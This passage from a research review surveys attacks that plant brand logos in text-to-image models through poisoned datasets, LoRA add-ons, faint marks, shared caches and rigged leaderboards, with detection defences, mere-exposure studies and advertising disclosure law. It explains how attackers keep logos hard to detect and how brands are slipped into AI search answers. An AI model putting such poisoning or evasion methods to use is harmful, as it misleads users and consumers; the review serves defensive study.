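Many models add a tree or a cloud without being asked, so the software then varies the prompt. It removes objects that appeared correctly, generates $N$ new pictures and asks the vision-language model whether each contains the suspicious object $o$. The stability score is the average confidence that it does:

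$$s_{\text{new}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s^{(i)}(o)$$

A high score indicates that the object persists, and the software flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. The tree usually disappears once the prompt changes, whereas an object planted with a trigger keeps appearing as long as the trigger remains.

A trigger-free logo can also appear whichever word is removed from the prompt, but it doesn't appear every time. If the vision-language model made no mistakes, a logo's average score would equal the logo inclusion rate, which was only 10.5% in the Midjourney test with a quarter of the images altered. A threshold low enough to flag such a logo would also flag many of the image generator's harmless habits. The software also checks for a logo only if it appears in the first picture. To discard minor details, it keeps only the objects that most answers mention, which could exclude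 a small emblem on a sleeve.

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues test attacks that replace objects, insert patches, add styles or produce a fixed picture, all with triggers. A patch is the closest of these to a logo. It is also hard for older methods to detect, since only about 29% of the prompts that *T2IShield* flagged in that test contained the trigger. How BlackMirror would perform on a logo planted without a trigger is unknown.

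### Looking for what recurs

The logo has to recur in the training images for the model to learn it, so a defender can look for that repetition. Set-based filtering does this by checking many images together instead of judging each alone. Jang and colleagues consider it the only effective defence against their attack, and they tried it with GPT-4o in two ways.

In the first, GPT-4o examined images one after another, with the earlier ones still available to it. It could judge several altered images to be natural, but once it noticed the logo in one, it consistently recognised it in those that followed. A user would therefore have to recheck the images from before the first detection.

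In the second method, the researchers joined four images into one picture and asked about all four at once. This often exposed the logo, but GPT-4o still missed some of the altered images. Jang and colleagues show a few examples but give no detection rates for either method and no false-alarm rates on clean sets. They say long inputs take a lot of computation and leave a more efficient method to future work.

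A grid of four images is a hard test because it often contains no repetition at all. If the poisoning ratio is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen images include at least two copies of the logo is

$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The second term is the chance of no copies and the third is the chance of exactly one.

| Poisoning ratio | Two or more copies among 4 images | Two or more copies among 20 images |
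|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 5% | 61% |
| 25% | 26% | 98% |
| 50% | 69% | over 99.9% |

At 25%, the lowest ratio in the trigger-free tests, a single page of 20 thumbnails will almost certainly contain the logo twice.

The viewer also has to notice the logos. If a viewer can make out each copy with probability $h$, and the copies are independent, then $hp$ replaces $p$ in the formula. With $p$ at 25%, the chance falls from 98% to 73% if half of the copies are legible, and to 26% if a fifth are. Small thumbnails could easily have this effect, so the images in the grid need to be large enough to show an emblem on a cup.

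An attacker can make repetition harder to find by altering fewer images, but then the model draws the logo less often. Lowering the poisoning ratio to roughly 8% would reduce the chance of seeing a repeated logo in a grid of 20 images to about one half. Jang and colleagues ran no trigger-free test at that level. If the logo inclusion rate stayed at about 42% of the poisoning ratio, as in the Midjourney test at a 25% ratio, the logo would appear in about 3% of generated pictures. The attacker would get little advertising, and a user who checked several grids would probably still find the logo.

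Checking the whole dataset helps even when very few of the images have the logo. Suppose someone shuffles 3,000 images, 30 of them with the logo, into 150 grids of 20. There is about a 95% chance that at least one grid contains two copies. But on average only two or three grids will, and the person has to notice a small repeated emblem in them after looking through many grids with nothing wrong.

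Logos tied to a word seem to escape this trade-off, since they worked well at a ratio of 5%, where a random grid of 20 images has two or more copies only 26% of the time. Sorting the images by caption would remove most of that advantage. If the attacker has put the logo on every backpack, a grid of backpack pictures will show it 20 times. The same applies to "4K, high quality" when only the altered images have that phrase in their captions. A checker could make one grid for each common word or phrase without knowing the trigger in advance, though nobody appears to have tried this.

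### Automatic searches and original copies

Software could do much of this work without GPT-4o. A defender lacks the reference images that Jang and colleagues gave their detector, but could mark every region that might be a logo, compare the regions with one another and look for groups of unusually similar ones.

An ordinary computer could compare every pair of regions. If 3,000 images have five candidate regions each, there are 15,000 regions and about 112 million pairs, but each comparison only requires multiplying two lists of numbers.

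False alarms would be a bigger problem. Tarot cards legitimately repeat many symbols, such as the pentacle, a star inside a circle that looks rather like a logo. Street photographs would contain real shop signs. The software could show the largest groups to a person, who would have to decide which ones belong. Blending also changes a logo's angle, colour and style from picture to picture, so some copies might not match one another.

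Comparing the images with earlier copies, if any exist, would be more decisive. A PSNR of 24.81 corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 brightness levels out of 255 across the picture. Software with both versions should detect a difference that large, and the largest changes should be around the logo. For instance, someone who recognised their downloaded images as part of the public Midjourney collection could fetch the same images from there and subtract one version from the other.

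This doesn't help with images that the attacker generated or photographed and never published in clean form. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can only confirm that a download matches what the publisher uploaded, and in this attack the publisher may be the attacker.

There appears to be no published test of either approach on the Silent Branding Attack. Testing an automatic search for recurring regions would be more valuable, because that search needs only the dataset.

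### Checking a trained model

A user who no longer has the dataset can look for the logo in the model's output. This is straightforward if they know which logo to look for, and Jang and colleagues measured their results this way. The earlier DIAGNOSIS method could likewise find its barely visible warp because the people looking for it had put it there and knew what to look for.

The victim of an attack usually has no such reference. Tools like CIDER, which identify brands in generated images, are of little use against a logo that no software can identify. A detector that flags anything resembling a logo would find the planted one, but it would also flag every harmless or made-up logo. So the user again has to look for repetition, this time across generated images.

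Repeated logos are harder to find in the model's pictures than in the training images, because the model draws the logo less often than the dataset contains it. At a poisoning ratio of 25%, 20 training images include two or more copies 98% of the time. In the Midjourney test, the model trained at that ratio drew the logo in 10.5% of its pictures, so 20 of them would include two or more copies only about 64% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 44 pictures, ideally from different prompts. It is therefore better to check the dataset before training, if it is available.

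If the victim also had a model trained on the clean dataset, they could generate images from both models with the same random seed, the number that fixes the initial noise, and the logo would stand out. But if they could get the original images, comparing the two datasets would be simpler than training a second model.

The victim can more easily compare the model's images with those it produced before fine-tuning. With a LoRA, this only requires switching off the added weights and repeating the same prompts and seeds. Fine-tuning also changes the style and composition, so subtracting one image from the other won't isolate the logo. But the victim can compare how often each emblem appears with and without the LoRA. An emblem that recurs with the LoRA and never appears without it must come from the LoRA's training, though it may not have been planted deliberately.

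The choice of prompts matters most when the logo depends on a concept. *Customization under Fire* (2026) tested LoRA files whose weights an attacker altered to tie a brand to a word such as "sportswear". The brand appeared in 91% to 96% of pictures when the prompt contained both that word and the LoRA's own style word. For neutral prompts, the alteration raised the rate by at most four percentage points. Someone who tested such a file on landscapes and kitchens would probably find nothing wrong, and they would have no training images to inspect. To find the logo, they would have to try many kinds of products, including the one the attacker chose.

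## 2025 and 2026: hidden logos, shared add-ons and other routes

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 leave the victim no poisoned dataset to search for a repeated logo. The attacker instead puts the logo in a model's weights, in a shared add-on, in the stored work of an online image service or, most unusually, invisibly in a finished picture.

### A faint logo that an editor makes visible

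Many people generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, researchers at the University of Waterloo showed that the first model can leave a nearly invisible logo in the picture, which the second then draws in full on a suitable object. In one example, a user asks for a person holding flowers and gets a picture that looks normal but has a very faint Chanel logo at the top. When the user asks an editing model to replace the flowers with a handbag, it draws a Chanel-style bag with the logo on it, although neither prompt mentioned a brand. The user might well blame the editing service, even though nobody has tampered with it.

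The faint logo differs from the pixels around it by 2 colour levels out of 255. Offsets of 1 and 2 were invisible for all six logos tested, and offsets of 4 or more were always visible, according to a standard estimate of the smallest difference people can see. An editing model can still respond to the faint logo because it processes and redraws the entire picture, even for a small edit.

The researchers hid the Mercedes-Benz emblem in pictures and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash add a car. The emblem appeared on the car far more often when the background was plain, because a busy scene has many stronger patterns that drown out a faint mark. The rate fell sharply once a picture's entropy exceeded 3. The Silent Branding Attack instead needs busy pictures, in which people overlook a visible logo.

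The emblem also appears more often when the edit suits the brand. When the emblem was hidden in 100 plain pictures, it appeared in 45% of the results if the request was for a car and 4% if it was for a bag. The editor presumably learned from its own training pictures to associate this emblem with cars. The emblem's appearance is therefore tied to a concept, even though the attacker never chose a trigger word.

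This favours famous brands, whose logos generally appeared more often than two patterns the researchers had designed themselves, a flower and a mountain. They tested these with requests for flowers and mountains, so the patterns had a natural connection to the edit that a new company's abstract emblem would lack. The Silent Branding Attack, by contrast, worked with invented logos.

### What the success rates count

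The researchers tested two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker runs a cheap or free image service, which changes each prompt to get a plainer picture and then stamps the faint logo on it. In the other, the attacker publishes a poisoned generator that people run on their own computers. This attacker can't change the prompts or the pictures, so the model has to produce both the plain background and the logo.

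For each logo, the researchers used 100 pairs of prompts, one to generate a picture and one to edit it. They chose pairs in which the edit suited the logo. A vision-language model then checked the edited pictures:

| Share of edited pictures with the logo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image service stamped the mark | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| Poisoned generator, where it had embedded the mark | 44.2% | 43.2% |
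| Same, counting only marks that were invisible before the edit | 31.2% | 33.2% |

In the test of the image service, the logo appeared in an average of 2.7% of edited pictures when there was no hidden mark, so the mark made the logo appear more often.

The headline figure for the poisoned generator, 32.2%, is the average of the last row. Like the row above it, it leaves out pictures in which the generator failed to embed the mark. The chance that a user's edited picture shows the logo is roughly

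$$P(\text{logo}) = a \times e \times v$$

where $a$ is the share of edits that suit the brand, $e$ the share of generated pictures with the mark, and $v$ the share of those that show the logo after a suitable edit. The tests put $v$ at about 44%. If we invent the other two, and suppose that a tenth of edits suit the brand and that 80% of pictures have the mark, the result is 3.5%.

The results also varied widely between logos. Gemini drew the Mercedes-Benz emblem in only 15% of edits when given pictures from the poisoned generator. The researchers suspect that the generator blurred the emblem's edges too much for Gemini to pick it up.

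### The retest of the Silent Branding Attack

Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model an invisible mark, because the training loss squares differences. Measured in pixels, a mark that shifts colours by 2 levels produces only 1/2,500 of the squared difference produced by a mark of the same size that shifts them by 100, so a model can leave out the faint mark with almost no increase in the loss. When the researchers gave the mark more weight in training, the model drew an obvious logo instead. They had to develop a training procedure that handles the layout and the mark separately.

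To find out how much this procedure contributed, they also trained FLUX with the Silent Branding approach. The resulting models rarely embedded a logo and did so only for Apple and McDonald's. All of those logos were visible. The researchers think these two appeared because the model occasionally draws such common brands anyway.

Jang and colleagues aimed for visible logos, and their poisoned FLUX models drew them in roughly a quarter to a third of pictures. The retest instead examined whether the approach could produce a mark people can't see, so it is not a failed replication.

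The brief description of the retest doesn't specify what the training images looked like. Their logos were more likely faint than clearly visible, since the purpose was to test a procedure for learning faint marks, and ordinary training would probably miss faint logos. If the logos were clearly visible and well blended, the result would conflict with that of Jang and colleagues.

### Redrawing the background

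The Waterloo researchers' defence exploits the attack's need for a plain background. Before the picture goes to the editor, software identifies the background and regenerates it by inpainting, without needing to know which logo to look for. A vision-language model then found no logo in 92.3% of the pictures for the poisoned generator and 87.4% for the image service.

These rates look less impressive when compared with having no defence. The attack put a logo in only about 44% of edited pictures, so if the check covered those pictures, as seems likely, about 56% would have counted as successes without the defence. The defence would then have reduced the logo rate from about 44% to 8% for the poisoned generator and 13% for the image service, which is still a large improvement. Some of the remaining logos may be unrelated to the attack. Apple had the lowest success rate, probably because editors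 sometimes draw its logo unprompted.

The user also gets a different background. The match between picture and prompt hardly changed on average, but that score wouldn't reflect the loss of a detail the prompt never mentioned. The method would also do little against a Silent Branding logo, which is in plain view on an object.

### A brand tied to "sportswear" in a shared add-on

People who wouldn't replace their whole image generator may still load a stranger's LoRA add-on to get a particular style. *Customization under Fire* describes PoisonLoRA, an attack that exploits this habit. The attacker makes a free imitation of a popular add-on and trains it both to reproduce the original's style and to draw a brand whenever the prompt contains a chosen word. In the main advertising test, the brand was Nike and the word was "sportswear".

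The attack is tied to a concept because its trigger is "sportswear", a word people type for their own reasons. A trigger-free add-on would also put the logo in pictures of kitchens and mountains, which would expose the attack sooner and advertise the brand to people with no interest in sports clothes.

With "sportswear" in the prompt, the five poisoned add-ons produced the Nike logo in over 90% of pictures, compared with 4% for clean ones. A single Nike logo on sportswear is therefore much better evidence of tampering than a cola logo from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which often produced cola logos without any attack.

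The logo depended less on the word on the sharing site Civitai than in the researchers' local tests. On Civitai, one poisoned add-on raised the logo rate for neutral prompts by 8 to 10 percentage points with three common methods of removing noise, and by 23 and 24 points with two others. Each rate comes from 100 pictures. Someone testing an add-on with unrelated prompts might therefore find the logo, depending on the software's settings.

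The planted behaviour can survive when users combine add-ons, as they often do. If the software simply adds the corrections together, each at a strength the user chooses, a second add-on doesn't delete the link between "sportswear" and Nike in the first. The researchers also trained the add-on to keep working when its weights change slightly. After as many as five successive merges with clean add-ons, all 100 test pictures for "sportswear" still had the logo. The add-on also worked on three base models it wasn't trained on, with success rates of 94% to 99%.

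The merging result probably depends on how the user merges. In a separate test, the brand appeared in over 90% of pictures when a poisoned add-on ran at full strength, but in hardly any at half strength. Five merges that each averaged two files equally would have left only about 3% of the original correction, so the perfect score suggests that the merges added the corrections at or near full strength.

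Control over the training seems to matter a lot. The researchers adapted four older attacks, including Nightshade, to a set of 50 images with a poisoning ratio of 20%, and the attacks produced the brand in only 6.0% to 7.4% of pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those attacks were designed for other purposes and larger datasets.

The detector PEFTGuard examines an add-on's weights directly, so it needs neither the training images nor the right prompt. In a test on 50 poisoned and 50 clean add-ons, its better versions flagged every poisoned one but also 16 of the clean ones. When the poisoned add-ons had targets that the detector had not seen in training, the best versions wrongly flagged 22 clean ones. If 1 in 100 shared add-ons were poisoned (a figure invented for illustration), only about 3% of the flagged add-ons would be poisoned, even at the lower false-alarm rate.

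*Customization under Fire* claims to be the first systematic study of this risk, but *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) made a similar claim a few months earlier. Checking add-ons one at a time may not be enough. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates two add-ons that seem harmless separately but alter pictures when a user loads them together, though none of its tests involves a logo.

### Half-finished pictures in a shared cache

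Some attackers may not need to supply a model or any training data. In *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) planted logos while acting as ordinary customers of a test image service. Two of them also worked on the hidden-logo study.

Their attack exploits approximate caching, which saves computing time. The service stores half-finished pictures from earlier requests. When a new prompt closely resembles an old one, the service continues from the stored picture instead of starting from pure noise, and can skip up to half of the steps. A picture's layout forms early, so the new picture keeps much of the old one's structure.

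The attacker submits prompts that mention a logo but otherwise resemble what other people request. If another customer's prompt matches one of them, that customer's picture starts from a state that may already contain the logo. To learn what people request, the attacker first reconstructs stored prompts from the service's response times and from similarities between its pictures. This took a median of 4,385 test requests per reconstructed prompt, a volume the service's operator could notice.

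Sun and colleagues tested the attack on their own rebuild of a caching system that Adobe had designed. They used 50 poisoned prompts for each of six logos and a million prompts by real users, taken from a public collection. With FLUX, 3,646 of the users' prompts matched a poisoned one, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed the logo. That is 58% of the matches but at most about 0.2% of all requests. With Stable Diffusion 3, more prompts matched (4,931), but only 1,360 pictures showed the logo, because the smaller model often failed to draw logos even when a prompt asked for them.

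The logo also stops appearing when the service deletes the stored picture, whereas a logo in a model's weights stays there. Operators can weaken the attack by choosing at random among several similar stored pictures or by refusing to store pictures with logos. Keeping each customer's stored pictures separate should prevent the attack, but the service would save less time.

### A Nike shirt on a leaderboard

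A poisoned model is useful for advertising only if people download it. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) argues that public rankings could give such a model the visibility it needs. Users already download many modified models from little-known publishers. In May 2025, modified versions made up about 14% of the 27.5 million downloads of text-to-image models on Hugging Face.

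In their image example, the researchers tied a Nike logo to the word "boy". They fine-tuned SDXL on 200 ordinary pictures and 300 pictures of boys in Nike T-shirts, with captions that didn't mention the brand. The share of pictures with the logo rose from 0.9% to 96.9% for new prompts containing "boy".

They found no public leaderboard that ranked image models by automatic scores, so they simulated one. The poisoned model rose from sixth to fourth for how well its pictures matched their prompts, but dropped slightly for image quality. A Nike shirt doesn't contradict a request for a boy, so it is unlikely to lower the prompt-match score.

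Other leaderboards ask visitors to vote between pictures from two unnamed models. The attacker could also use the logo to cheat there, by requesting a picture of a boy and voting for the one in which he wears Nike. In a simulation, this method identified the poisoned model without any errors. Suri and colleagues submitted nothing to a real leaderboard, so it is unknown how many extra downloads a higher rank would bring.

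### What each attacker has to control

| Route | What the attacker controls | What brings out the logo | What the victim can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Branding dataset | Images in a shared dataset | Ordinary prompts | All the training images |
| Hidden mark from an image service | The service's prompts and pictures | A related edit | Finished pictures |
| Hidden mark from a downloaded generator | The generator's weights | A related edit | Pictures and weights |
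| PoisonLoRA | The add-on's weights | A word such as "sportswear" | Pictures and weights |
| Leaderboard model | The model's weights, possibly some votes | The word "boy" | Pictures and weights |
| Shared cache | Requests sent as an ordinary customer | A prompt similar to the attacker's | Finished pictures |

These routes can't be ranked fairly by success rate, because the researchers counted different things. The hidden-logo rates leave out failed embeddings, and the cache's 58% leaves out the vast majority of users, whose prompts matched nothing.

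Still, the two attacks that put a visible brand in the weights and tied it to a word both had success rates above 90%, though they work only if the victim accepts a file from the attacker. An attacker with only a customer account doesn't need the victim to accept a file, but reaches far fewer people.

Control over the weights may also make it faster to plant a brand. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a generator respond most to a concept, using models that draw a coarse picture first and then add detail. Training only those parts cut training time by 82.9%. They list planting unauthorised brands as a possible use, but their main measurements concern removing unwanted concepts.

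### Evidence of real-world use

All of these results come from the researchers' own tests, and none of the studies documents a case of someone planting a logo in pictures the public generated. The Waterloo researchers kept their poisoned models on their own machines and edited pictures through their own accounts.

The PoisonLoRA tests came closest to real use. The researchers uploaded poisoned add-ons to Civitai and a similar site, Liblib, and generated pictures with the sites' own software. On Civitai, the Nike logo appeared in 96% to 100% of pictures for the chosen word. They kept the poisoned files private and deleted them afterwards. They also report that "benign-looking variants" of popular add-ons received more than 100 downloads within a day. This suggests that people can start using imitations quickly, but it isn't evidence that they have done so with a poisoned one.

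The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A planted Nike logo on sportswear would look much like ordinary brand bias, and PoisonLoRA points out that an attacker could dismiss it as a random artefact.

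## Covert advertising: what unnoticed logos do, and which disclosure rules apply

Anyone who plants a logo for advertising assumes that showing people a brand has value even if they don't notice it. Jang and colleagues base this assumption on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer things they have seen repeatedly. They measured how often the logo appeared and whether people could spot it, but not whether people liked the brand more afterwards. The commercial case for the attack therefore depends on other research, much of which used meaningless shapes or well-known brands.

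### Liking something without recognising it

People who repeatedly see something neutral, such as an unfamiliar shape, tend to like it slightly more, even if they learn nothing about it. Too much repetition can reverse the effect. It is harder to say whether repeated exposure to a planted logo makes people like it more when they don't notice it.

Jang and colleagues cite an experiment on this question. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (1980), Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed 24 people irregular black octagons in dim light, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Each person saw ten octagons, five times each. They then saw ten pairs of octagons under normal conditions, with one old and one new octagon in each pair. For each pair, they chose which octagon they liked better and which they thought they had seen before.

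Participants identified the old octagon 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 liked the old octagons better, while only five recognised them at a rate above chance. The preference appeared only in choices that people felt at least half sure about. When they said they were guessing which octagon they liked, they chose the old one 48% of the time.

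The result is statistically significant but less reliable than it looks. The published test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 240 choices as independent, although each participant made ten of them. Participants were also told to pay close attention to the flashes, whereas someone looking at a picture of a kitchen has no reason to pay attention to the logo on a mug.

Later attempts had mixed results. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no increase in liking for things that people hadn't recognised, whether or not those things had a meaning.

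de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, used a technique that can hide a picture for longer than a brief flash. Students wore red and green glasses, so that each eye could receive a different image. One eye received a meaningless outline for a second while the other received rapidly changing patterns, which usually kept the outline out of awareness. Other outlines went to both eyes and were easy to see. After every exposure the students reported whether they had seen an outline, and the researchers excluded any outline that someone had seen when it should have been hidden, or missed when it should have been visible.

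The first experiment began with 1,005 students. Repetition slightly increased liking for visible outlines, with an effect size of 0.17 (0.2 is conventionally small), compared with 0.02 for hidden outlines. But the difference was not reliable when the researchers directly compared the two conditions in the 544 people with complete data for both, and they drew no strong conclusion from this experiment. A smaller second experiment used faces and found an increase in liking only for those that people had been aware of.

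They also point out that asking people afterwards whether they recognise something, as the older experiments did, tests their memory, so a person may have seen an octagon briefly and forgotten it. This matters less for advertising than for theories of the mind, because a planted logo is in plain view and many viewers may notice it for a moment and then forget it. The 1980 result could be relevant to those viewers even if the participants did see some of the octagons.

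### Familiar brands in the background

Research on incidental brand exposure comes closer to the attacker's plan. In *The power of strangers* (Ferraro, Bettman and Chartrand, 2009), people saw photographs of everyday situations that happened to include a brand. *Subconscious encounters* (2008), a news report on the research, describes pictures of ordinary people near bottles of Dasani water. When participants then chose one of four brands, those who had seen these pictures were more likely to pick Dasani, even if they were unaware of having seen it.

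Ferraro and colleagues report four studies and attribute the effect to perceptual fluency, meaning people process something more easily when they have encountered it before. The effect also depended on how participants reacted to the type of person shown with the brand. An attacker can't control that, because the user's prompt determines who appears in the image.

Two other findings support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about planted logos. *Brand choice via incidental social media exposure* links repeated views of as little as five seconds to increased choice of a brand, but participants saw brand messages, which promote a product more directly than an emblem on a sleeve does. *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of brands and logos, reports a correlation of 0.72 between how familiar a logo is and how much people like it. That correlation is strong, but it doesn't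 show that familiarity causes liking, because good products could make a logo both better liked and more widely seen.

*Automatic Effects of Brand Exposure on Motivated Behavior* (Fitzsimons, Chartrand and Fitzsimons, 2008) reported that people exposed to Apple logos behaved more creatively than people exposed to IBM logos. Independent teams have had great difficulty reproducing similar reported effects of incidental cues on behaviour, so this result is a poor basis for predicting what a planted logo would do.

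Reviews that combine many studies suggest that subliminal advertising has modest effects. Trappey's *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* found a correlation of only 0.0585 between subliminal advertising and people's choices. If two equal-sized groups chose between two products, and half of all the people chose the advertised one, this correlation would mean that about 53% of the exposed group chose it, compared with 47% of the other group.

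Product placement, where a brand appears in a film or programme, is a better comparison because the brand is visible. *The effectiveness of brand placements* (Babin, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of placements and found that they had a strong effect on whether people remembered seeing the brand, but only small or modest effects on how people felt about it and whether they chose it. Placements worked better when the brand was connected to the plot.

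An unrequested logo on a mug has no connection to the subject of the picture, so it resembles the less effective kind of placement. Prominent placements were also easier to remember, and Babin and colleagues found no significant evidence that prominence put people off. But an attacker who makes the logo more prominent also makes it easier to find in the training data.

### What carries over to a generated picture

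A viewer has to encounter the logo often enough for repetition to matter. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed each octagon five times. In the main Silent Branding tests, the logo appeared in 10.5% to 45% of the Midjourney models' pictures, depending on the poisoning ratio. To encounter it five times, a viewer would have to see an average of about 48 pictures at the lower rate or 11 at the higher rate. The person who trained the model could easily see that many in an evening, but a customer who looks at six pictures in an online shop would encounter the logo an average of 0.6 to 2.7 times.

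These are upper limits on what the viewer takes in, because the viewer may never look at a logo at the edge of a picture. The logos also differ from picture to picture, and some are garbled. Repeated exposure to slightly different versions may still make the general shape familiar, but the shape experiments repeated the same figure each time.

New brands have a further difficulty, because someone who has grown fond of an unknown emblem may not know which company it belongs to. People who saw Dasani bottles could choose Dasani a few minutes later because its name was on the list. A preference for an unknown emblem is useful only if the person sees the emblem again while choosing a product and the effect has lasted until then. A famous brand avoids this problem but has less to gain from becoming slightly more familiar.

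Jang and colleagues' method would make a good experiment fairly easy to set up. Researchers could generate matching pictures with and without a new logo, show each version to a different group, and later ask everyone to choose between products with unfamiliar logos. They would also need to ask whether people had noticed the logo. If the true effect were as small as Trappey's average, each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published, so the marketing value of a planted logo is unknown.

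### Unlabelled brands in AI answers

Researchers have also tested similar covert promotion in text. People increasingly turn to generative models instead of search engines for ideas. According to *Customization under Fire*, this creates a growing commercial incentive to manipulate the models' output.

Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, tested whether one mention of an invented brand in a web article could reach the answers of AI search systems. These systems retrieve passages from the web, and a language model writes an answer from them. Software rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 articles to mention the brand without recommending it or giving the model instructions. The questions put to the systems didn't name the brand.

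In the most favourable conditions, a passage with the brand was among the first ten results for 82.2% of questions, and up to 62.7% of answers mentioned the brand. These figures are for brands that suited the topic and questions that a language model wrote from the original articles, without seeing the altered sentence or the brand. The tests also assumed that the search system had already collected the altered article, which an outsider can't guarantee.

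These results show that an unlabelled brand can pass through an AI system to someone who never asked about it. They are weaker evidence about whether the reader would notice. Even the best method had a median of about 2.8 on a measure where 1 would mean the edited text was as natural as the original. An automatic measure like this can't determine whether a person would suspect advertising. The reviewers in the Silent Branding tests were looking for edited pictures, so their answers can't determine this for images either.

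### Who would have to disclose the payment

In a hypothetical case, a company pays a specialist to add its logo to a collection of attractive pictures and share it online. A hobbyist downloads the collection, trains a model on it and gives some of the model's output to a small shop, which uses the pictures to advertise its bags. In one of them, the company's logo appears on a cup beside a bag. The hobbyist and the shop have received no payment and do not suspect that the company paid the specialist.

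Real chains could be longer. *Customization under Fire* describes users who merge several add-ons and upload the result for others. These users can pass on planted behaviour without knowing it. The sharing sites mostly check preview images and text, and they lack tools for finding hidden behaviour in the weights.

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case like this. The main disclosure rules differ in whom they cover and in what makes disclosure necessary:

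| Rule | Whom it mainly covers | What makes disclosure necessary |
|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act, section 317 | Radio and television stations | Payment for the material broadcast |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Most businesses | A misleading act or omission that matters to consumers' decisions |
| EU Audiovisual Media Services Directive | Television, on-demand video and video-sharing platforms | Promotion in return for payment, or self-promotion |
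| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | A hidden commercial purpose likely to affect a decision |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Businesses dealing with consumers | Much the same as the EU directive |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Certain uses of AI, whether or not anyone has paid |

### United States

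The US broadcasting rule goes back to the Radio Act of 1927. Section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934 now requires a station that directly or indirectly receives money or something else of value for broadcasting material to announce who paid for it. A related provision, added in 1960, requires anyone who pays or accepts payment to include something in a programme to report the payment before the broadcast.

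Neither rule covers a picture on a shop's website. Even if a television station showed the picture, the station would have received nothing for it. The company paid for changes to a dataset without knowing whether any programme would use the results. The station must make reasonable efforts to learn about payments from the people it deals with, but asking the shop would reveal nothing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has broader powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the agency doesn't have to prove that a business intended to deceive. In a 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC said that an advertisement can break the law by misleading people about its commercial nature or source. A shopper would assume the shop had chosen everything in its picture and would have no reason to suspect that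 another company had paid for the emblem on the cup.

By contrast, the FTC doesn't consider disclosure necessary under section 5 when a company merely pays to have its product or brand shown in someone else's entertainment. In 2005, FTC staff rejected a request to make disclosure of such payments mandatory, partly because a placement usually makes no factual claim about the product, so viewers have no claim to trust too much. The emblem on the cup also makes no factual claim.

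A shop's advertisement isn't entertainment, though, and a film's owner normally knows about the placements in it, so the FTC could treat the planted logo as deceptive. The agency would still have to show that the hidden payment mattered to shoppers' decisions, which is hard to argue if they didn't notice the logo.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, fit this case less well. They cover promotional messages that people are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser. An endorser must disclose any connection with the seller that could affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect. The shop has no connection with the company and may never have heard of it. Shoppers might take an emblem on the bag itself for the bag's brand, but the problem would then be that the picture misrepresents the product.

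The hobbyist probably has a stronger claim to disclosure than the shopper. The dataset's page doesn't mention that someone altered the training pictures to advertise a company, which would matter to most people deciding whether to download them. A case against the company or the specialist could rest on this omission, without evidence that the logo made anyone buy anything.

### European Union

EU law has prohibited surreptitious advertising and subliminal techniques in television advertising since 1989. The current rules are in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010, which the EU amended in 2018 to cover video-sharing platforms. Product placement means including a brand in a programme in return for payment or something similar, and viewers normally have to be told about it. A brand's appearance counts as surreptitious advertising only if the programme's provider intended it as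 advertising.

The shop's still picture falls outside the directive. A broadcaster that used it unknowingly would not have been paid to show the logo or have intended to advertise. Video-sharing platforms must tell users about advertising in a video if the uploader has declared it or the platform knows about it, and neither would be the case here.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers still pictures too. A business can break it by not disclosing a practice's commercial purpose when that purpose isn't clear from the context. The omission must also be likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities can act without proof that the business was negligent or meant to mislead.

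The rules most clearly cover the company, because it is a business and it paid for the promotion. The specialist may also be covered, either as a business or for acting on the company's behalf. The hobbyist is probably not a business. The shop is a business, but the commercial purpose of its own advertisement is clear, and it isn't acting on the company's behalf.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so authorities don't have to assess their effect on consumers. One is using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a business has paid for the promotion. A magazine article with the picture would be editorial content, but a shop's advertisement isn't. In a 2021 case about the retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that free use of pictures could count as payment, but required a definite link between the payment and the publication.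 A payment to a dataset's maker is only remotely connected to a magazine's later use of one of the resulting pictures.

The list also includes falsely creating the impression of not acting for business purposes, which could apply if the specialist uploads the dataset while posing as an ordinary enthusiast. As in the United States, it looks easier to prove that the person who downloads the data was deceived than to prove that the person who sees the picture was.

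### United Kingdom

In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the EU consumer rules with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act still prohibits hiding a commercial purpose and disguising paid promotion as editorial content, so the analysis of the company, hobbyist and shop is much the same. Enforcement is stronger because the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

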